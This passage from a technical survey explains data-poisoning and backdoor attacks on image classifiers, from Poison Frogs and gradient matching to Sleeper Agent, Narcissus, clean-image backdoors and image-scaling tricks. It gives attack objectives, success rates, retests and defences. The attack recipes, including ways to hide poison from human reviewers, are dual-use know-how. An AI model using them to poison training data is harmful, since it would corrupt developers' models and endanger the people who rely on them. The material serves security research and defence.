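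Shafahi and colleagues first tested their attack on the case where a developer retrains only the last layer of a finished network. They took InceptionV3, trained on ImageNet, and retrained its last layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 pictures of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time adding one poisoned image and targeting a different test picture, and it succeeded every time. The median confidence of the wrong answers was 99.6%. Overall accuracy, 99.5% without poison, fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

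The success rate was also 100% when no pixel could change by more than 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Such a limit is called a perturbation budget, and most later papers use one in place of the β term.

Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score depended on the last layer having more adjustable weights than training images. It had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one. With many more images than weights, it might have had to misclassify a few, and the poisoned frog would have been an obvious candidate.

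### Retraining the whole network

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The network was a small version of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 design. Shafahi and colleagues started from a trained copy and let every layer adjust for another ten passes through the data. They call this end-to-end training, although the network starts with good features rather than learning from scratch.

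A single poisoned image failed here. Retraining changed the earlier layers until the poisoned frog's features were back among those of the other frogs, and the boundary in the last layer hardly moved. In the worked example, this would move the poisoned picture from (6.8, 1) back to about (0.5, 1). The line would settle near 5.25, and the target at 7 would remain an aeroplane. The attack had relied on the early layers computing aeroplane features for a picture of a frog, and retraining on that picture corrected this flaw.

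To prevent the correction, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before altering it further:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b

With γ at 0.3, each poisoned frog image contains the target aeroplane at 30% opacity, so the early layers can separate the two images only by ignoring content they share. They can still do this for one frog. With 50 different frogs, the network needs features that separate the target from all 50 at once, and the small network often failed to learn them. The target's features then moved towards those of the frogs, while the decision boundary stayed where it was.

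With 50 poisoned images and a 30% overlay, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. Fewer images or a fainter overlay lowered the rate. The attack made the network classify aeroplanes as frogs in 53% of trials when the targets were chosen at random, and in 70% when they were the 50 aeroplanes the network had been least sure about. Shafahi and colleagues also changed one part of a successful attack at a time. It failed without the overlay, without the feature collision, and when all 50 poisoned images came from the same frog.

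The overlay makes it harder to call the poison clean-label. The researchers say that labellers would often miss a 30% overlay in such tiny pictures but would notice a 50% one, and that some of the frog pictures overlaid with aeroplanes don't look clean even at 30%. An attacker could hide the overlay by using an image that changes when software resizes it.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the victim's network. Two networks trained on the same pictures have different feature spaces, so a poisoned frog that is close to the aeroplane in one may be far from it in another. The attacker can try to make the pictures collide in many networks at once, but each network adds hundreds or thousands of numbers to match, and the target then tends to become visible in the poisoned picture. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried this with pictures of hooks and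 a fish as the target in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, and a fish became visible in some of the hooks.

Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, places several poisoned images around the target instead of on top of it. In the worked example, the attacker could put two poisoned frogs at (7, 5) and (7, −3), with the target halfway between them at (7, 1). Each frog is 4 units from the target, 20 times as far as the collision attack's single frog at 6.8, but any straight line that has both frogs on one side also has the target on that side. A line can easily pass between the target and the single frog.

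Zhu and colleagues prove the general version. Every linear classifier that puts all the poisoned images in one class must also put the target there exactly when the target's features are a weighted average of theirs, with weights that aren't negative and add up to 1. The attacker usually can't achieve this exactly in every network and so minimises the remaining distance, added up over m substitute networks that resemble the victim's:

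½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

Here xⱼ are the poisoned images, fᵢ gives the features in network i, and cᵢⱼ are the weights, which can differ between networks. Dividing by ‖fᵢ(t)‖² stops networks with large feature values from dominating the sum. No pixel may change by more than 25.5 out of 255, a tenth of its range.

In Zhu and colleagues' main test, the victim fine-tuned the last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class. Five of these, 1% of the set, were poisoned ships, and the target was a frog. Zhu and colleagues made the poison with 18 substitute networks of six designs, and switched off random parts of the networks at each step so that the images wouldn't fit any one of them too closely. They then attacked eight victim networks, two of which had designs not among those six. Across 50 different target frogs, the success rate was above or close to 50% for most of the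 victims, while feature collision did not exceed 50% on any of them.

The attack almost always failed when the victim retrained every layer. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once, and the success rate rose above 60% against designs the attacker had used as substitutes. It remained low against GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the substitutes.

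### Simulating the victim's training

A developer who trains from scratch starts with random parameters, so there is no feature space for the attacker to aim at. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, therefore returned to the attacker's actual goal and wrote it as two nested problems:

choose the poisoned images X to minimise L(t, false label; θ*(X))

where θ*(X) minimises the ordinary training loss on the clean images together with X

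The inner problem is the victim's training, which produces the parameters θ*. The outer problem is the attacker's, and its loss measures how badly those parameters fit the target with the false label. Solving the outer problem exactly would require retraining the network after every small change to the poison and calculating how each pixel affected the result, which takes far too much computation for a deep network.

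MetaPoison takes a partly trained network, runs only two steps of training on data that includes the poison, measures how the loss on the falsely labelled target has changed, and adjusts the poisoned pixels to lower that loss. It does this for 24 networks at different stages of training and averages the results. It occasionally restarts a network with new random parameters. The poison then has to work at any stage of training and from any starting parameters, since the attacker can't know either.

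The victims trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set. Huang and colleagues succeeded in 40% to 90% of attempts, depending on the network design and the pair of classes. Feature collision succeeded in none. Huang and colleagues' attack allowed pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255 plus a slight shift in colour, and used no overlay. When the victim retrained a finished network instead, about 25 poisoned images in 50,000 were enough for a 100% success rate.

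The poisoned images didn't collide with the target in feature space or even lie among the images of the target's class. The attack therefore doesn't need the feature collisions used in Poison Frogs, and a defence that looks for images lying among those of another class may miss it.

Huang and colleagues also uploaded their poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its design. At a poison rate of 0.5%, more than 15% of attempts succeeded, though this figure comes from only 20 trained models.

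### Matching gradients

MetaPoison was too slow for large datasets. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that poisoning ImageNet with it would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor, while the paper's own method, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

Every training example produces a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how the next training step will change each parameter. If attackers could add the target to the training set with a false label, its gradient would push the model towards the false answer. With correct labels they can't, but they can alter other images so that the gradients of those images, added together, point in the same direction. The attacker minimises

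1 − ⟨g_target, g_poison⟩ / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

where g_target is the gradient of the target with its false label and g_poison is the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images with their correct labels. The value is 0 when the two point in the same direction, 1 when they're at right angles and 2 when they're opposed. The gradients (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) give 0, although one is five times as long as the other. The formula ignores length because the size of gradients varies greatly during training.

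Geiping and colleagues prove that if the directions stay close enough and the training steps are small enough, each step that improves the model on the poisoned data also makes the false answer more likely. But their attack aligns the gradients only for the parameters of a single trained network, so they tested whether the alignment lasts through the victim's training. In a poisoned network, it stayed positive on average throughout. In a clean network it turned negative, meaning that ordinary training pushed the target away from the false label.

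The attacker also has to allow for data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting, cropping and mirroring images during training. On CIFAR-10, augmentation by the victim cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose back to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same kinds of random changes while making the poison.

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 1% and a perturbation budget of 16. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts, MetaPoison in 42.5%, the Bullseye Polytope objective (from a 2020 variant of the convex polytope attack) in 3.75%, and the Poison Frogs objective in 1.25%.

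On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training images by gradient matching, with a perturbation budget of 8, made a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassify the target image 80% of the time. This was the first targeted attack with correctly labelled poison to work on a full-sized ImageNet model trained from scratch.

The low rate is misleading because the attack takes all its base images from one class, the one that the attacker wants as the answer. In ImageNet, 0.05% of the 1.2 million training images is about 600, and an average class has about 1,200. To make a model classify an otter as a Labrador, an outsider would therefore have to supply roughly half of the Labradors. The CIFAR-10 attacks require a smaller share, since 500 images are a tenth of a class. Huang and colleagues had noticed the same limit and tried spreading the poison over all ten classes of CIFAR-10. This succeeded in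 40% to 50% of attempts but needed a poison rate of 10%.

### How much success depended on the test

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues argued in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) that the published success rates depended heavily on how each team set up its tests. They first repeated the original experiments as closely as they could, running 100 trials of each with randomly chosen targets and classes. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and the convex polytope attack in 88%. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

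- Both original papers had attacked networks pre-trained with Adam, one of the standard procedures for adjusting parameters. With stochastic gradient descent, the more common choice for image networks, and ordinary data augmentation, feature collision fell to 51% and the convex polytope attack to 19%.
- When the victim used a different network design from the attacker's, both fell below 20%.
- When the researchers mirrored the target image from left to right, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time.
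- The original tests had fine-tuned networks on images from the same collection that had trained them in the first place. With separate collections, feature collision did worse, though the convex polytope attack didn't.

Some of the supposedly clean-label images were also visibly damaged. The paper shows a cat that the feature collision attack made unrecognisable and an aeroplane that the convex polytope attack covered in noise. With a perturbation budget of 8, every attack in the study became less effective.

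The mirrored target is the most serious problem for an attacker in the physical world. Geiping and colleagues, for example, imagine an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. The attacker can't know the angle at which the scanner will scan the bag, and if mirroring the picture is enough to defeat the attack, a different angle probably is too. The attacker could use gradient matching to target many views of the bag at once, but each additional view makes the task harder. A backdoor avoids this problem because it works on any image that contains the trigger.

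Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that tested every attack under the same rules, with a perturbation budget of 8, random targets, and standard training with data augmentation. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. "Known network" means the victim fine-tuned the last layer of a network the attacker had, and "unknown network" means the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's. TinyImageNet is a set of small images in 200 classes.

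| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

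The poison rate was 1% in the CIFAR-10 tests. The TinyImageNet results for models trained from scratch come from only 25 trials each, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Feature collision poses little threat to models trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues, Geiping and colleagues and the benchmark measured success rates of 0%, 1.25% and 1.3% respectively, each on different networks, although the attack reached 52.5% on a shallow six-layer network with a very large perturbation budget. Developers who fine-tune a well-known public network still face a real risk, because in the benchmark Bullseye Polytope succeeded in most attempts when the attacker had the same network.

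### The replies

Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-authored the benchmark paper and all four attack papers from *Poison Frogs* to *Witches' Brew*, so the criticism did not come from a rival group. His groups accepted it and used the benchmark to test their next method. This speaks well of their candour, but it also means that most of the evidence up to 2020 came from one circle of researchers.

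Geiping and colleagues responded with their own results on the benchmark's CIFAR-10 test, in which the victim network is trained from scratch. Poison made with a single ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of attempts on another ResNet-18, 36% on the similar MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11, an older type of network, for an average of 29.7%. When they made the poison with six networks, two of each design, success on VGG11 rose to 35% and the average to 40.7%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can therefore make poison with several designs, but this helps only if they include the victim's or a similar one.

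The same point counts against one of the criticisms. Schwarzschild and colleagues made their convex polytope poison with one network and tested it on other designs. They write that the original paper hadn't considered unknown networks, but Zhu and colleagues had used 18 substitute networks to attack two designs they hadn't trained on. By using only one network, the retest left out the part of the method meant for unknown networks, so the 7% in the table probably understates how well the method works.

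Geiping and colleagues also tested the attack on Cloud AutoML, a commercial service, using a poisoned ImageNet, a perturbation budget of 32 and one target image. The false label was among the model's top five answers in all five runs, but it came first in only one.

Gradient matching did far better on ImageNet than on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, even though both tests used a perturbation budget of 8. The difference probably has several causes. On ImageNet, the attacker knew the network's design and controlled about half of a class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. ImageNet photographs also have many more pixels, so the same limit per pixel allows a larger total change.

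### Retests in 2025 and 2026

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that average success rates can also hide large differences between targets. They used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify each of 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10 as each of the nine other classes. For each of these 900 attacks, they trained eight networks at a poison rate of 1%. The average success rate was 78.9%. All eight networks gave the false answer in 58.7% of the attacks, but no more than three did in 17.4%.

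The average is much higher than the benchmark's, but the test conditions differed. Xu and colleagues wanted to measure the strongest possible attack, so their attacker knew the clean training data, the network design and the training procedure. The benchmark also counted victim networks whose designs the attacker didn't know.

They also looked for a way to predict which targets are vulnerable without attacking them. They trained 100 clean networks from different random starts, each for 40 passes through the data, and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training. Images that the networks classified correctly early and consistently were harder to poison. For some of the false classes, the attack's average success rate was 47.3% on these images, compared with 93.8% on images that the networks often got wrong. Shafahi and colleagues had seen a smaller version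 of this effect in 2018, when the aeroplanes their network was least sure about were the easiest targets.

The false answer matters as well, since the same picture can be easy to turn into one class and hard to turn into another. To measure this, Xu and colleagues take a clean model and calculate the smallest single training step, on the target with the false label, that would change the model's answer:

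δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model with parameters θ − ηg gives the false answer

where θ stands for the clean model's parameters and g is the gradient of the target with the false label. A small δ means that the model is already close to making the mistake.

Xu and colleagues take the results to show that the attacks are weaker than people think, because a fair test would use the hardest targets. That makes sense for an attacker, such as the owner of the bag, who needs one particular picture misclassified. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred pictures can use the same measurements to pick the easiest, and the attack succeeded against those nearly every time. Even the 47.3% success rate on hard targets would worry most developers, though it is for an attacker who knows almost everything about the victim.

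Researchers still use the older attacks to test new defences. In *SAGE* (October 2026), Han, Atefi and colleagues tested a defence that compares each training image with a small set of images that experts have already confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every test against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. The defence discarded less than 2% of the training data.

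However, Han and colleagues assume the developer already has some confirmed poisoned images, which someone must first find. Their tests and those of Xu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so neither study shows whether the 80% success rate reported on ImageNet in 2020 would hold for the larger models and datasets that developers use now.

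## Correctly labelled poison that plants a hidden trigger

Simply pasting a trigger onto correctly labelled images of the target class hardly works as a way to plant a backdoor. To make a model classify images containing the trigger as birds, for example, the attacker would add it to photographs of birds and leave their labels alone. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a small black-and-white corner pattern like the one in BadNets. Even when they poisoned 1,250 images, a quarter of the chosen class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, about 75 poisoned images had been enough.

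A network can recognise a correctly labelled bird from its beak and feathers, so training on the picture does little to teach it the trigger. With the usual loss function, each example pushes up the score of its labelled class by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. A bird with p = 0.99 produces a push of 0.01, while a picture with p = 0.1 produces a push of 0.9, 90 times as large. A large push strengthens the link between the label and everything in the picture, including the trigger. False labels produce large pushes automatically, but a clean-label attacker has to get them some other way or find a trigger that the network learns more easily.

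The attacker could also poison far more images, but this damages the model. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that the simple method had to poison about 70% of the images in a CIFAR-10 class. At that share, accuracy on clean images of the class fell from 94% to around 85%, the lowest of any class, so a developer who tested each class separately would probably notice.

### Making the picture harder to recognise

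Turner and colleagues altered the birds so that the network could no longer recognise them easily. They call the result a label-consistent backdoor, because a person still agrees with the label. Before adding the trigger, they look for the altered image x′ that does the following:

maximise L(x′, y, θ) while ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y is its true label, θ is the parameters of a network the attacker has trained, and L is the loss. The attacker looks for a small change to the picture that makes this network do as badly as possible on it. Such changes, called adversarial perturbations, normally serve to fool a finished model. They often work on other networks too, so the picture is also hard for the victim's network to classify during training.

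The limit ε was 300, measured over the whole image rather than per pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a change of this size spread evenly would alter each value by about 5.4 out of 255 (300/√3,072), though individual values can change by much more. With 75 images altered within this limit, 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes.

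Turner and colleagues checked that the trigger was responsible. They poisoned 300 pictures of cars and measured the loss on them throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss was about as low as on clean images, or lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high when the trigger was absent, even though the network classified ordinary cars well. The network had learned to label these pictures from the trigger rather than the car.

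They also tried using an image generator to move each picture 20% of the way towards another class. This was less effective, perhaps because the generated pictures were blurry. A network can learn to label a blurry picture correctly with only a weak link between trigger and label, and that link fails when the test image has clear content. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the link has to be strong enough to outweigh them.

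The original trigger was easy to see, so Turner and colleagues also made a faint version by raising or lowering the pixel values by 16 instead of replacing them. They put it in all four corners of the image because data augmentation made a trigger in one corner nearly useless. The faint version needed about 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set.

A reviewer of the training data would see a slightly distorted bird with faint marks in the corners. Turner and colleagues inspected some of the distorted images and found that every label still fitted. The attacker can use the marks at full strength in the test image, though anyone would notice them. In every class where the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength trigger succeeded almost every time.

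### Keeping the trigger out of the training set

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash removed the visible trigger from the training images altogether. Their method, described in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), adapts feature collision. Instead of matching the features of one particular test image, each poisoned image matches those of pictures that carry the trigger:

minimise ‖f(x) − f(s)‖² while no pixel of x differs from b by more than ε

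Here f gives the features of an image, x is the poisoned image, and b is the base image, such as a terrier. The image s comes from the class the attacker wants misclassified, such as slot machines, and has the trigger pasted on it. The poisoned image looks like a terrier, but its features are close to those of a slot machine with the trigger. Training on it with the label "terrier" shifts the decision boundary so that the model also classifies slot machines with the trigger as terriers.

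If the poisoned images matched only one photograph of a slot machine, the backdoor would work only on that photograph. So in each round, the software draws new photographs, pastes the trigger on them at random positions, and pairs each poisoned image with the photograph whose features are closest. Over thousands of rounds, the poisoned images spread out to match the whole group of triggered photographs.

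Saha and colleagues tested this on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, the training set had 800 clean images of each class and 100 poisoned images labelled as the target class, a poison rate of 5.9%. The poisoning changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. The victim retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, and the attacker had the same network. The trigger was a random pattern of coloured blocks covering less than 2% of the picture.

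Poisoning cut the model's accuracy on pictures that carried the trigger from 98.7% to 43.7%, an attack success rate of about 56%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by only about one percentage point. A BadNets attack, run for comparison with 100 falsely labelled images and a visible trigger, cut accuracy on triggered pictures to 42.4%. Hiding the trigger and keeping the labels correct therefore made the attack only slightly less effective.

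That holds only for a victim who keeps the network's features. When the victim retrained three layers, the model got 64.6% of the triggered pictures right, compared with 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer. The attack is also weaker when it has to work on pictures of any class. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, it succeeded on 69.3% of triggered pictures from one chosen class, but on only 30.7% when the pictures came from all the other classes.

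A reviewer of the training set would see an ordinary terrier, perhaps with slight noise, and would find no trigger because the coloured square appears only in the test image.

### Training from scratch

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, wanted a hidden trigger that would work on networks trained from scratch. They used gradient matching again, but replaced the gradient of a single test image with an average over many pictures that carry the trigger. The attacker takes training pictures of, say, dogs, pastes the trigger on them, labels them "cat", and averages their gradients. The attacker then alters correctly labelled cat pictures until their average gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the dogs. The falsely labelled dogs are used only for this calculation and never enter the training set.

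On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set) and a perturbation budget of 16, this basic version succeeded 34% of the time. Souri and colleagues then made two changes. Retraining the attacker's network several times while making the poison, so that the images suited a network already affected by them, raised the success rate to 59%. Without retraining, poisoning the images with the largest gradients instead of random ones raised it from 34% to 63%. Both changes together raised it to 85%.

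Souri and colleagues also tested the older attacks under the same conditions, using networks of three designs trained from scratch. On average, Sleeper Agent succeeded 80.5% of the time, the hidden-trigger attack 4.1% and the label-consistent attack 3.7%. The last figure is a little unfair because Turner and colleagues hadn't limited the change to each pixel in the label-consistent attack, so Souri and colleagues faded its alterations to fit their limit. The result suggests that this attack needs changes a careful reviewer might see, but not that the published version fails.

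On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 44% of the time with ResNet-18. This meant altering about half the images in one class, as with earlier gradient matching on ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images was 67.8%, compared with 69.8% for an unpoisoned network.

Smaller changes and fewer images both weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell to 37% with a perturbation budget of 8, and to 25% with 50 images instead of 500. Poison made with one ResNet-18 worked only about 30% of the time on other designs. An attacker who used several designs, none of them the victim's, reached 54% on average. Success also varied widely around the averages, from nearly complete for some pairs of classes to very low for others.

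Souri and colleagues show pairs of original and poisoned training images that are hard to tell apart. The trigger, a small, colourful patch, appears only in the test image. A reviewer who saw such a patch after the model was deployed could search the training set for it and find nothing.

### Optimising the trigger itself

In all these attacks, the trigger is an arbitrary pattern that the network has to learn to connect with a class. Zeng and colleagues designed one that already resembles the class as far as a network is concerned. Their attack, Narcissus, looks for a single pattern δ that, added to any picture of the class, makes a network even more certain of the correct answer:

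minimise over δ: Σ L(x + δ, t, θ) while no value in δ exceeds 16

The sum covers the attacker's own pictures x of class t, and θ denotes the parameters of a substitute network. If the class is bullfrogs, δ becomes a concentrated pattern of the features that network uses to recognise bullfrogs. The victim's network learns the pattern quickly because it fits what the network is already learning about bullfrogs.

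Narcissus requires the attacker to know much less than the other attacks do. Hidden-trigger attacks and Sleeper Agent need pictures from other classes in the victim's dataset, or a network trained on them. Narcissus needs pictures of one class and any public collection of a similar kind. In the test on TinyImageNet, the substitute network trained first on Caltech-256, which shares no classes with the victim's dataset, and then briefly on the bullfrog pictures.

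Zeng and colleagues poisoned 50 of the 100,000 TinyImageNet images, or 0.05%. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the poisoned data labelled 85.8% of triggered test images from the other classes as bullfrogs. Among older attacks that also aim at every class, the best clean-label attack had a success rate of 1.7%, and BadNets with false labels reached 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, the new attack had a success rate of 97.4% with 25 poisoned images (also 0.05%). On PubFig, a set of celebrity faces, it reached 99.9% with three poisoned photographs out of 12,454.

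TinyImageNet has 500 images per class, so the attacker supplied a tenth of the bullfrog images. On CIFAR-10, the attacker supplied only 0.5% of the class.

In the training set, a reviewer would see a bullfrog covered in faint, fine-grained noise, which an automatic filter can detect more easily than a person can. For the test image, the attacker triples the strength of the pattern, to 48 out of 255. Zeng and colleagues justify this by arguing that people check test images less carefully and often have no time to check them, for example when the images come from a car's camera. The pattern still has to cover the whole picture, which is harder to do on a physical object than sticking on a patch. Zeng and colleagues also designed a small square version of the trigger for physical objects, optimised to work at different positions, angles and colours.

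### A trigger that needs no training

Making a Narcissus trigger takes a substitute network and about a thousand rounds of optimisation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derived a trigger on paper, without using any images. They wanted a fixed pattern that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation in photographs, which they express as

maximise δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ while no value in δ exceeds 1

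Here Σ is a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together in natural images. Multiplying by its inverse gives a high score to patterns that photographs rarely contain.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Brightening both gives a score of 2/(1 + 0.9), or about 1.05, while brightening one and darkening the other gives 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. For a whole image, Yang and colleagues prove that if brightness tends to change smoothly between neighbours, the best pattern alternates light and dark at every pixel, like a chessboard.

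On CIFAR-10, they added this pattern to 20 images (0.04% of the training set) with a perturbation budget of 10, and reported an attack success rate of up to 95.7%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they poisoned 520 images with a budget of 16 and reported a success rate of more than 83%. Those 520 images were 0.4% of the training set but roughly 40% of one class.

Yang and colleagues argue that the poisoned images still look clean, and that a reviewer would at most notice a slight fine texture. Shrinking a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels cancels out the light and dark ones, so some ways of preparing images for training may remove the pattern.

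### Choosing which images to poison

Turner and colleagues distorted images of birds to make them hard to recognise. Some images are already hard to recognise, and an attacker who poisons those gets part of the same advantage without distorting them. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, studied how to find such images when the attacker supplies only one class and knows nothing about the rest of the dataset.

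Their main method uses a public pre-trained network to calculate each picture's features. It then measures how far the picture lies from its 50 nearest neighbours in the same class:

s(x) = (1/50) Σᵢ [1 − cos(f(x), f(xᵢ))]

Here xᵢ are the neighbours, and cos is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. A picture of a typical aeroplane has many close neighbours and a score near 0, while a picture of an unusual one has a higher score. The attacker poisons the pictures with the highest scores. This selection method requires no training and works with any trigger.

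The table shows results for ResNet-18 when the attacker poisoned 5% of one class, choosing the images either at random or by this method. For CIFAR-10 that is 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set, and for a collection of traffic signs it is 0.19% of the training set. The "blended" trigger is a second picture laid faintly over the whole image, and the wave trigger, called SIG, is a regular pattern of light and dark stripes.

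| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, unusual images | Traffic signs, random images | Traffic signs, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 31% | 86% | 6% | 10% |
| Blended | 29% | 45% | 36% | 39% |
| SIG | 50% | 76% | 48% | 55% |

The gains are large on CIFAR-10 but small on traffic signs, probably because the pre-trained network had learned from ordinary photographs and was poor at identifying unusual signs. Nguyen and colleagues describe the improvement on traffic signs as consistent, but their results include exceptions. In a second method, they trained a network to distinguish the attacker's class from unrelated public pictures and chose the images with the highest loss. With the blended trigger and a different victim network, VGG19, one version of this method succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 25% for randomly chosen images.

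The choice of images also matters for Narcissus. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when Nguyen and colleagues chose typical images, 56% with random images and 90% with unusual ones. Since it rarely succeeded with typical images, the trigger alone can't account for all of the attack's success, and the network must learn most of the backdoor from the poison.

The 56% is also far below the 97% that Zeng and colleagues reported for the same number of random images, on the same dataset and type of network. The difference may come from the choice of class, since Zeng and colleagues attacked the bird class and Nguyen and colleagues used aeroplanes in their main tests, or from other details of the set-up. The 97% looks like a favourable case rather than what an attacker should expect.

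A reviewer has no good reason to reject a correctly labelled picture just because it is unusual. Honest datasets contain many such pictures, such as aeroplanes photographed from odd angles. However, a BadNets trigger patch is as visible on a correctly labelled picture as on a falsely labelled one.

*Diversity Matters* (2026) chooses which images to poison by grouping them by their features and picking one from each group, so that the poisoned images are as varied as possible. However, it gives them false labels. It treats clean-label selection as a separate problem, since a clean-label attacker may be able to choose only from the class that the trigger is meant to produce. In malware detection, earlier work found that harmless programs make better poison when they resemble malware, according to *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026). A detector has trouble recognising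 such programs as harmless.

### Leaving the images alone and changing the labels

In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct but the images may be altered. A clean-image backdoor uses unaltered images with some false labels, so it is a form of dirty-label poisoning despite its name.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a company that collects its own photographs and pays an outside firm to label them. The firm can't add a trigger to the images, so it looks for a feature that some of them already have and uses that as the trigger. If it labelled every picture taken on a cloudy day "bird", for instance, the model might learn that clouds mean "bird".

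Clouds are a poor trigger because an attacker can't easily add them to a picture, so the attack uses a simple calculation on the pixels in the bottom right corner:

g(X) = Σᵢ K · Xᵢ

Here Xᵢ contains the corner's pixel values in one colour channel, K is a grid of weights, and the dot means multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results. The attacker calculates this score for every training image and gives the false label to the highest-scoring ones. With 50,000 images and a poison rate of 1%, those are the top 500. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold for the backdoor.

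When the model is in use, some ordinary pictures will exceed the threshold by chance and set off the backdoor. For any other picture, the attacker changes the corner pixels slightly until its score is high enough. The attacker can tell from the weights which pixels to brighten or darken, so the change can be small enough to go unnoticed.

A reviewer would find nothing by looking only at the training images, whose hashes would match those of the originals. As with BadNets, comparing the images with their labels could expose the poison, but the reviewer might take the false labels for the ordinary carelessness that companies expect from outside labellers.

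The attacker's main difficulty is that many false labels lower the model's accuracy on clean images. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to find natural features that a network can learn from very few examples. They report that accuracy falls by less than one percentage point and that the method worked on six datasets.

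## Images that change when they are resized

In an image-scaling attack, unlike the attacks described so far, the reviewer sees a different picture from the one the model trains on. For example, a reviewer might open a file and see a cat, but when the training software shrinks the image to the size the network needs, the result shows a dog. Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), and a year later other researchers used it to hide poisoned training data.

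### What shrinking leaves out

Most image networks accept only one size of input. VGG19, a common network for object recognition, takes pictures of 224×224 pixels, and InceptionV3 takes 299×299. Photographs in collections like ImageNet are usually larger, so software shrinks them first. It calculates each pixel of the small picture from some pixels of the large one, and algorithms differ in how many they use.

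Nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks a picture by copying some of its pixels and ignoring the rest. Suppose a picture shrinks from 896×896 pixels to 224×224. The scaling ratio, which is the old width divided by the new one, is 4, so the software copies one pixel from each 4×4 block, or 50,176 of the picture's 802,816 pixels. An attacker who sets those 50,176 pixels decides what the small picture shows.

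Bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, which gives smoother results. But some widely used software averages only two pixels in each direction, however much the picture shrinks. In the same example, it reads at most four pixels from each block, about a quarter of the picture, and the rest has no effect on the result.

Area scaling averages all 16 pixels of the block, which makes the attack much harder. Suppose every pixel in a block has a brightness of 100 and the attacker wants the small picture to have 20 at that point. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker only has to change one pixel from 100 to 20, and the block still looks grey from a normal distance. With area scaling, the same change lowers the average only to 95. To lower it to 20, the attacker has to darken at least 13 of the 16 pixels, nearly all of them to black, which anyone would notice.

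### Hiding one picture inside another

The attacker wants the smallest change to an ordinary picture that makes it shrink to a different one. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the attack of Xiao and colleagues in essence as

minimise ‖Δ‖² while ‖scale(S + Δ) − H‖∞ ≤ ε

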